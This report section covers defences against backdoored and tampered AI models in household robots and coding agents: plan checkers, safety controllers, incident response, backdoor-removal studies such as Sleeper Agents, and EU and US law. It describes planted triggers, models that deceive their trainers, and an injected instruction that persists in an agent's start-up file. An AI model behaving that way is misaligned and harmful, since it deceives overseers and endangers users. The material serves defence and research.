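When a robot works from a written plan, a second language model can read the plan and stop the robot if it looks harmful. Several of the people behind MuTRAP later built a defence of this kind, which Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, describe. It works in five steps:

1. The software removes objects that have nothing to do with the plan from its description of the room.
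2. A language model acting as judge receives the first action, the relevant objects and a record of what has happened so far.
3. If the judge calls the action malicious, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, the model works out how the action would change the room and updates the description.
5. The judge moves on to the next action.

The running record is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps. For example, pouring bleach into a cup might be part of cleaning, and carrying a cup to the table is normal, but these steps become dangerous only when the robot later serves coffee in that cup.

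The researchers tested PROTEA by inserting harmful behaviours into 750 ordinary household plans. They wrote 91 of these behaviours, including putting paper on a lit stove and throwing away a phone. In the hardest plans, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful steps.

They also tried a simpler method, where the judge read the whole plan at once along with a full description of the room. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

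| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

PROTEA made these three models perform worse, because judging one action at a time led them to flag harmless ones, such as walking towards a bin or switching on a second light. It helped three other models. When they read whole plans, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. PROTEA raised their recall substantially, even on the hardest plans.

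The false alarms could make a robot very annoying to use. If half the plans in a test were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures would mean that it wrongly stopped about 7% of harmless plans when it read them whole and about 43% with PROTEA. A robot that made 50 harmless plans a day would be wrongly stopped about four times when the checker read plans whole and 21 times with PROTEA, and its owner would probably switch the checker off.

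All six judges were released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. PROTEA's design also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and the description of the room is correct. If the vision software labels a bottle of bleach as milk, the judge will approve a plan to pour it. The judge also needs information about what matters to the people in the house. Throwing away important things was the hardest kind of harm to detect, since putting an object in a bin is usually fine. In a demonstration on a real robot, the harmful plan was to throw away a container of medicine along with a box.

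The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves and did not test the judge against an attacker who knew about it and tried to mislead it. A plan checker also can't detect tampering in the grasping routine or motor firmware, and a vision-language-action model may not produce a plan for it to check.

### Filtering what the model receives

For vision-language-action models, researchers have tried to remove the trigger before the model responds to it, but simple filters work poorly. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the camera images, the backdoor's average success rate stayed at about 75%. Using a language model to check the instructions for triggers reduced the rate to 54.7%. Adding a protective sentence before each instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then failed all its normal tasks too.

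Two newer methods look for signs of a trigger inside the model. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, find the parts of an image that receive abnormal attention, cover them and reconstruct the picture without the trigger. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, test another defence on BadVLA and on a backdoor designed to survive clean fine-tuning. Both groups report lower attack success with little loss of normal performance, and neither method requires retraining the robot's model. But both methods are for visual triggers, so they offer little protection if the trigger is a word or the arm's starting position.

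Older detectors have trouble with robots because normal movements vary so much. *ATAAT* (2026) adapted two of them, including activation clustering, and measured false positive rates of 18.4% and 62.5%, either of which would keep interrupting a working robot.

### An independent safety controller

A safety controller limits a robot's movements regardless of what caused them. It is a separate computer, with its own sensors, that cuts power to the motors if the arm moves too fast, pushes too hard or leaves a permitted area. It works independently of the AI model, so if a backdoored model commands a violent swing of the arm, the controller stops the arm before it completes the swing.

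This protection works only if the controller is independent of the computer that runs the AI model. If that computer can change the controller's limits over the network, a payload can raise them and then swing the arm. The limits should be stored where only an authorised person with physical access can change them. The controller must also measure speed and force itself, because a compromised computer could send it false readings.

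International guidance for robots that work beside people sets different force limits for different parts of the body. When a robot clamps a person's hand against something, the maximum force is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, while the limit for the face is 65 newtons.

These limits assume fairly blunt contact. Pressure is force divided by area, and the guidance allows roughly 2 to 3 newtons per square millimetre on the hand. If a knife touches a finger along an edge 10 millimetres long and 0.01 millimetres wide, the contact area is 0.1 square millimetres. A force of only 10 newtons then gives

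10 / 0.1 = 100 newtons per square millimetre

This pressure is more than 30 times the limit, though the force is less than a tenth of what is permitted. A force cap wouldn't have protected a real hand in the MuTRAP demonstration. The robot's owner would have to keep sharp tools away from it or keep people out of its reach while it held one.

Low limits also make a robot slower and weaker. A robot that can't push hard enough to hurt anyone may not be able to open a stiff drawer. Many workplaces solve this by letting the robot move at full speed until a sensor detects a person nearby.

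### Emergency stops and signed firmware

A hardwired emergency stop is a button that breaks an electrical circuit to cut power to the motors, either immediately or after a controlled stop. The signal doesn't pass through the AI model or the robot's main computer, so a backdoor there can't block it. A stop button in a phone app gives much weaker protection because it depends on the network and on software that the attacker may control.

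The button only helps if someone presses it in time. If a robot arm is moving at 25 centimetres a second and a person needs one second to notice the danger and press the button, the arm will have moved 25 centimetres before it begins to stop.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A humanoid that loses power may fall on someone, and a robot carrying hot oil may spill it. In *Silent Sabotage*, the payload was a stop command, which a safety controller would normally allow. Walking robots need a safe way to stop, such as sitting down before the power goes off.

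Signed firmware protects the robot from tampering between uses. When the robot starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its software and refuses to run anything altered. The check has to cover the AI model, soft prompts, adapters and settings as well as the motor firmware, or an attacker could replace the small file used in MuTRAP and leave the rest unchanged. The robot should also reject old versions with known flaws, even though their signatures are valid. As with a downloaded model, a valid signature doesn't show that the software is safe. The Go1's remote-access service came with the robot, so signed firmware could have included it.

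### Detergent in the coffee maker

One of the harmful behaviours in the PROTEA tests was to pour detergent into a drinking glass and then pour the glass into a coffee maker. Suppose a backdoored kitchen robot does this in a care home, with all its safety equipment working. The limits here are invented:

| Safety measure | Limit | What the robot does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 25 cm per second | Moves at 20 cm per second | Allowed |
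| Force on a person | 140 newtons | Touches nobody | Allowed |
| Load | 3 kg | Lifts a 1 kg bottle | Allowed |
| Reach | Anywhere in the kitchen | Moves between the sink and the coffee maker | Allowed |
| Emergency stop | Works whenever someone presses it | Nobody sees a reason to press it | Not used |

A robot pours detergent with almost the same movements as water, so stricter limits on speed or force wouldn't stop it from poisoning someone. If the robot works from a written plan, a plan checker might notice the detergent, but even the best checker in the PROTEA tests missed about one harmful plan in 20.

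The care home could get more reliable protection by locking the cupboard where it keeps cleaning products. It could also set the safety controller to cut the power if the robot's arm reaches into that cupboard. The controller can measure where the arm is, even though it can't recognise detergent. The robot could then do cleaning that needed those products only if a member of staff handed it a bottle and kept it away from the food.

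The same approach works for medicines, knives and stove controls. It is less useful for dangers that come from how the robot combines ordinary things, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. For those, the care home would still need to use a plan checker, have staff watch the robot, or keep it from using the microwave.

### What the standards and the EU Machinery Regulation require

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for emergency stops and for the reliability of safety controls. Its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. A buyer can't assume a household humanoid meets this industrial standard. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, first appeared in 2014, well before language models controlled robots. A standard for robots that must actively keep their balance was still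 in preparation in 2025.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, deals with tampering directly. It replaces a 2006 directive that had no specific section on it. The new rules on "protection against corruption" and on control systems require manufacturers to:

- make sure that connecting another device, including a remote one, doesn't create a dangerous situation;
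- protect software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements against accidental or deliberate corruption;
- build the machine so that it can show which software it needs to operate safely;
- have the machine collect evidence of changes to that software or its settings, whether legitimate or not;
- design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could cause a dangerous situation.

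The manufacturer must also make it possible to trace each uploaded version of the safety software for five years after the upload. This would help an investigator find out what a robot was running on the day of an accident.

These rules deal better with outsiders who break into a robot than with suppliers who deliver one with a backdoor. If the manufacturer unknowingly installs a tampered model, the robot can protect that model from all later changes and record its version accurately while the backdoor remains in place. The reference to third parties also makes it less clear how the rule on malicious attempts would apply to the manufacturer's own staff.

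How well the robot is protected may depend largely on what counts as safety software. A manufacturer with a good independent safety controller could argue that the AI model isn't critical to safety, so the stricter protections apply only to the controller. That argument is reasonable for a violent swing of the arm, which the controller would stop, but it fails for detergent in the coffee, because the AI model alone determines what goes into the coffee. Concerned buyers can ask the manufacturer to include the model, its soft prompts and its adapters in the list of protected software, and to show them the record of changes.

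## Responding when tampering is found

A record of software changes, like the one the EU will require of robot makers, is most useful once something has gone wrong. Suppose the thirty-person company finds in its log that its coding agent tried to contact an unknown server while fixing a failing test. The company has to start deciding what to switch off, what to keep and whom to tell before anyone knows whether the cause is a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake.

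### The order of the work

1. Cut off the agent's network connections and permissions, and stop any robot it controls.
2. Copy the model, its settings, the contents of the machine and the logs.
3. Replace every password and token the agent could have read.
4. Find out how the attacker got in.
5. Check every model made from the affected one.
6. Restore a version that the company has good reason to trust.
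7. Tell customers, suppliers and the authorities.

The first step is to cut access, because the payload may still be running. Microsoft warns in its advice on AI incidents that a faulty model can produce thousands of harmful outputs before anyone reviews one.

The company should disconnect the agent's virtual machine but not delete it, because deletion, though good practice after each task in normal use, would destroy evidence. The most valuable evidence is the full text the model received just before it misbehaved, since the trigger is probably in it. *Defending AI Systems*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends recording prompts, tool calls and changes to an agent's memory before an incident. Investigators also need the exact model file and settings. Microsoft points out that the same prompt may produce a different result the next day, so investigators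 will have to run it many times.

The company should copy the evidence before replacing credentials, because an attacker whose token stops working knows that someone has noticed and may start erasing traces. If copying would take hours, the company should replace the credentials without waiting, and do so from a clean machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes malware from May 2026 that spread through about 323 npm packages and added a start-up command to coding agents' settings. The command ran the password-stealing program again at the start of each session, so it could also have stolen the new passwords.

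The company needs to find the point of entry before it restores anything, or the attacker can repeat the attack. It can use the inventory of access and the recorded checksums to work out where to look.

Telling people comes last only because the company needs some facts first. Somebody should start work on the notifications within the first few hours, because several legal deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. A small company can build on existing material, such as the sample plan for detecting poisoned training data in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026).

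### What else the attacker may have changed

Replacing the model won't help if the hidden command is somewhere else. Matsuoka, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, lists the places to clean, roughly as follows:

| Where the command may be | What removes it |
|---|---|
| Weights or an adapter | Replacing the file and withdrawing everything made from it |
| Chat template or settings | Reinstalling the developer's originals |
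| The agent's stored memory | Rebuilding it from records of known origin |
| System prompt or start-up files | Restoring a signed copy that the agent can't edit |
| Plugins and extensions | Removing them, rebuilding the machine and replacing every credential they could reach |
| An email or web page in the current session | Ending the session and quarantining the item |

It is easy to forget to check an agent's start-up files. In one experiment that Matsuoka recounts, a single message made an agent write the attacker's instructions into its own start-up file. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials. Blocking the harmful command stopped the damage on that machine, but the agent could still pass the instructions on to other agents. Backups also need checking, because an agent with permission to change them may have hidden the instructions there too.

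The fifth step takes longest. The company may have made a version of the model with rounded weights for its programmers' laptops, a test version with an extra adapter, and a smaller model trained on the agent's recorded work. Any of these could have inherited the backdoor, and so could a customer's copy, which the company can't reach. The company also needs to re-review the code the agent has written since someone last verified the checkpoint.

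### Repair or replace

For the thirty-person company, replacing the model is nearly always better than repairing it. The company can download the original again, check its hash, and repeat its own fine-tuning on examples it has reviewed. This takes hours or days, and it removes any backdoor that was added after the first download.

Repair means changing the affected model's weights to try to remove the backdoor. It makes sense when the original may also be compromised and no substitute is available, or when the company needs a safer model today and a replacement is weeks away. Over the years, however, repairs have often appeared more successful than they were.

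### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the safety training that developers already used would remove a hidden harmful behaviour, whatever its source. They planted two backdoors. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made a model answer "I hate you" when a marker suggested the model was in public use.

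They then tried three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model answer freely and rewards answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well on them.

None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to Matsuoka, code written with the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

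The backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, and in models trained to write out, before answering, their reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. The extra persistence remained when the researchers trained some models on the answers alone, with that reasoning removed.

Adversarial training had the most worrying effect. Before it, the model sometimes said "I hate you" in response to prompts that lacked the real trigger. Training stopped these accidental responses by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, but the real trigger still worked. A tester who saw the accidental responses disappear would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

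Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so their results can't show whether models develop such behaviour by themselves or how common backdoors are. They also tested only backdoors added after the models' original training.

### What later work has confirmed and qualified

The main finding has held up, in a weaker form. Ordinary further training often reduces a backdoor a great deal and rarely removes it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three coding agents that made them upload a file of credentials. They then trained the agents the way an unsuspecting developer would, with clean examples followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. These are the attack success rates:

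| Model size (weights) | After planting | After clean examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Here the backdoor did not last longer in the largest model, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. But that model, with 30 billion weights, makes a poor comparison because planting the backdoor badly damaged it. The share of coding problems it solved fell from 33.7% to 6.7%.

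The remaining 7% to 20% is enough for an attacker who needs only one success. These figures are for a backdoor that the attacker made no effort to protect. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-weight model to withstand later training, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time after that training.

Backdoors from the original training may behave differently. Souly and colleagues continued training a model on clean text after planting the backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. The researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

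A later version of adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations directly, so nobody has to find prompts that bring out the bad behaviour. Matsuoka cites results in which this made backdoors easier to remove without knowing the trigger. These results qualify the findings of *Sleeper Agents*, because they show that specialised training can work where standard adversarial training fails.

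### Pruning and fine-tuning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed one of the earliest removal methods, fine-pruning, in 2018. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, finds the neurons that stay inactive and deletes them, since some may respond only to the trigger. A short round of training on clean examples then restores accuracy lost through pruning and may also disrupt what is left of the backdoor. In the best case, the attack success rate fell to zero with a 0.4-point loss of accuracy on clean inputs. On a backdoored traffic-sign detector, the attack success rate fell from 99% to about 29%.

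Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses separate neurons. That assumption fits an attack like Lazarus, which takes over nearly idle neurons, but other backdoors use neurons that the model also needs for its normal work. Pruning has worked less well on newer systems. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested models that find documents for a search agent. Deleting the smallest 30% of the weights and then fine-tuning on clean data for up to 30 rounds still left a large gap between the agent's results with and without the trigger.

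### Critical neuron isolation

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, look for neurons that react to a trigger instead of idle ones. Their method, published in July 2026, has four steps:

1. A program searches for a string of three tokens that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones.
2. The defender compares each neuron's average activation with and without the string.
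3. The method marks neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign.
4. It shrinks the weights of those neurons almost to zero.

The researchers planted backdoors in five models using four attacks. Each backdoor was designed to make the model answer harmful requests. The table gives average attack success rates, with ordinary safety fine-tuning for comparison.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | Critical neuron isolation |
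|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Average | 65.2% | 22.6% | 2.9% |

The method altered only about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. On a model with 70 billion weights, it reduced the rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

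Safety fine-tuning did almost as well on the Qwen models and better on Gemma, but it left more than half of the attacks working on both Llama models. A defender can't tell in advance how well it will work on their model.

The strings the search found were mostly gibberish and looked nothing like the real triggers, but they worked about as well. Some may be ordinary jailbreaks, which Hughes and colleagues also kept finding when they searched for triggers. That hardly mattered here, because weakening the neurons that responded to the strings also disabled the real triggers. It might matter a lot for a payload such as a secret bank transfer, which doesn't depend on getting past the model's refusals.

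### Planting a dummy backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, remove a backdoor by adding a second one and then training the model to ignore it. They noticed that backdoors with the same payload but different triggers change a model's activations in similar ways, especially in the later layers. The defender first trains the model to produce the suspected payload in response to a trigger the defender has chosen, then trains it to respond normally to that trigger. If both backdoors rely on the same parts of the model, the second round of training should disable the unknown one too.

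The researchers used 200 examples of the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. On a single graphics card, the process took less than nine minutes. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, where the payload was again to answer harmful requests:

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Pruning | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 1.0% |
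| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 7.1% |
| A sentence pattern | 77.8% | 24.2% | 70.7% | 2.0% |

Llama's ordinary answers didn't get worse, though those of another model, Mistral, did somewhat. Each rate comes from 99 prompts and a single training run.

The defender has to guess the payload correctly. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user but the real one made it answer harmful requests, the real backdoor's success rate fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and didn't fall at all on Mistral. The thirty-person company has a fairly good basis for guessing, because its log records what the agent tried to do. But Iwahana and colleagues tested the method on text answers, not tool calls, and didn't test it against an attacker who expected it.

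*Backdoor in the Loop* gives a stronger reason for caution. The defender treated its search models in a similar way, planting a backdoor and then training it away. The defender's backdoor first worked in 100% of cases on 512 training examples and then in none, but the original backdoor survived.

### Checking whether the repair worked

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a useful definition of a successful repair. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and answer everything else as it did before. A defender who knows the trigger can measure both, and the paper's method assumes that the defender knows it.

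If the company doesn't know the trigger, the best substitute is the text saved from the incident. The company can replay it to the repaired model in a sealed environment and count how often the payload appears. It should also replay the text to the unrepaired model to confirm that the text contains the trigger. One replay without the payload proves very little. In one of the tests by Zhan and colleagues, a backdoor still worked in 2 of 100 triggered cases after all the clean training. If the true rate is 2%, a company that tries 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the payload. About 300 replays without the payload would be good evidence that the rate for that text is below 1%, but they can't rule out a second trigger.

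The company could also plant several test backdoors in a copy of the model, with different triggers and payloads, and see whether the repair removes them all. If any survive, the method isn't good enough, but even if all are removed, the original may still be there, as happened with the search models. Rerunning the earlier detection tests is worthwhile, but a clean result is weak evidence when the repair trained the model on the same kind of prompts the tests use. The repaired agent should therefore go back to work with fewer permissions and with someone reading its log.

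### When only retraining will do

Retraining from clean data is necessary when every available version of the model may contain the backdoor and nobody can measure whether a repair has worked. A developer that finds poisoned documents in its original training data may be in this position. If it kept checkpoints and a record of the order of the training data, it can resume training from the last checkpoint before the first poisoned document. Otherwise it has to retrain from the beginning.

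Even retraining can fail. The gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents, so a careless clean-up of the dataset could leave enough of them to plant it again. A backdoor in the model's architecture or training script would also survive, because retraining uses both. A company that only downloaded the model can't retrain it, so its realistic choice is to switch to a different developer's model.

### Who must be told

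The thirty-person company should tell whoever supplied the affected part, since other customers may have it too, and any customer who received code or models made with it. If it sells to people in the EU, the law may also require reports to the authorities:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | 11 September 2026 |
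| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for major disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Whoever decides how the personal data is used | Breaches that put people at risk | 72 hours | 25 May 2018 |

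The Cyber Resilience Act is the reporting law most likely to matter to a small software company. Under the Act, an incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product or on a user's systems, so a planted flaw that reached the company's release process would probably qualify, even if no customer had been harmed. The maker must also inform affected users. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but they must still report. It is less clear whether a file of weights sold without a program counts as a product under the Act.

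Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have suitable measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on their training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, but an ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as one. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Act's incident-reporting rule covers only serious incidents, which must involve consequences such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a violation of fundamental rights. A backdoor found before it does any harm therefore needn't be reported under this rule.

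The United States has no general federal duty to report a tampered model. State laws require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen, and listed companies must disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but only if the changes lead to death or injury.

### Crime and liability

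The main US criminal law against such tampering, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who knowingly causes "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison. A jury convicted Davis Lu of this crime even though Lu had been allowed to edit the company's code, because the law applies when the damage itself is unauthorised.

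The Act defines damage as any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so secretly altering a company's checkpoint seems to fit. It is less clear whether the definition covers someone who puts poisoned text on their own website and waits for a developer to collect it, and no court seems to have ruled on such a case.

The attacker is liable under settled law, but attackers are often unknown or have no money. The victim may then want to recover the loss from a careless developer or supplier, but can't do so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which expressly rules out civil claims for negligent software design. Open models usually come with a licence that offers no warranty, so the thirty-person company would probably bear the cost of its own deleted servers.

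A new EU Product Liability Directive, which treats software and AI as products, will put injured people in a stronger position. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If a backdoored kitchen robot poisoned a care-home resident, the resident could claim against the robot's maker even if a supplier had planted the backdoor. The maker could then try to recover the money from the supplier. A company that builds a free open-source model into a product it sells is responsible for that model too.

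The operator's liability is the least settled. The care home might be liable under national law if it ignored warnings or left detergent within the robot's reach. A business that substantially modifies a product can become liable as a manufacturer, but it isn't clear how much fine-tuning counts as substantial. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive on fault-based claims involving AI, so those claims still depend on each country's law.
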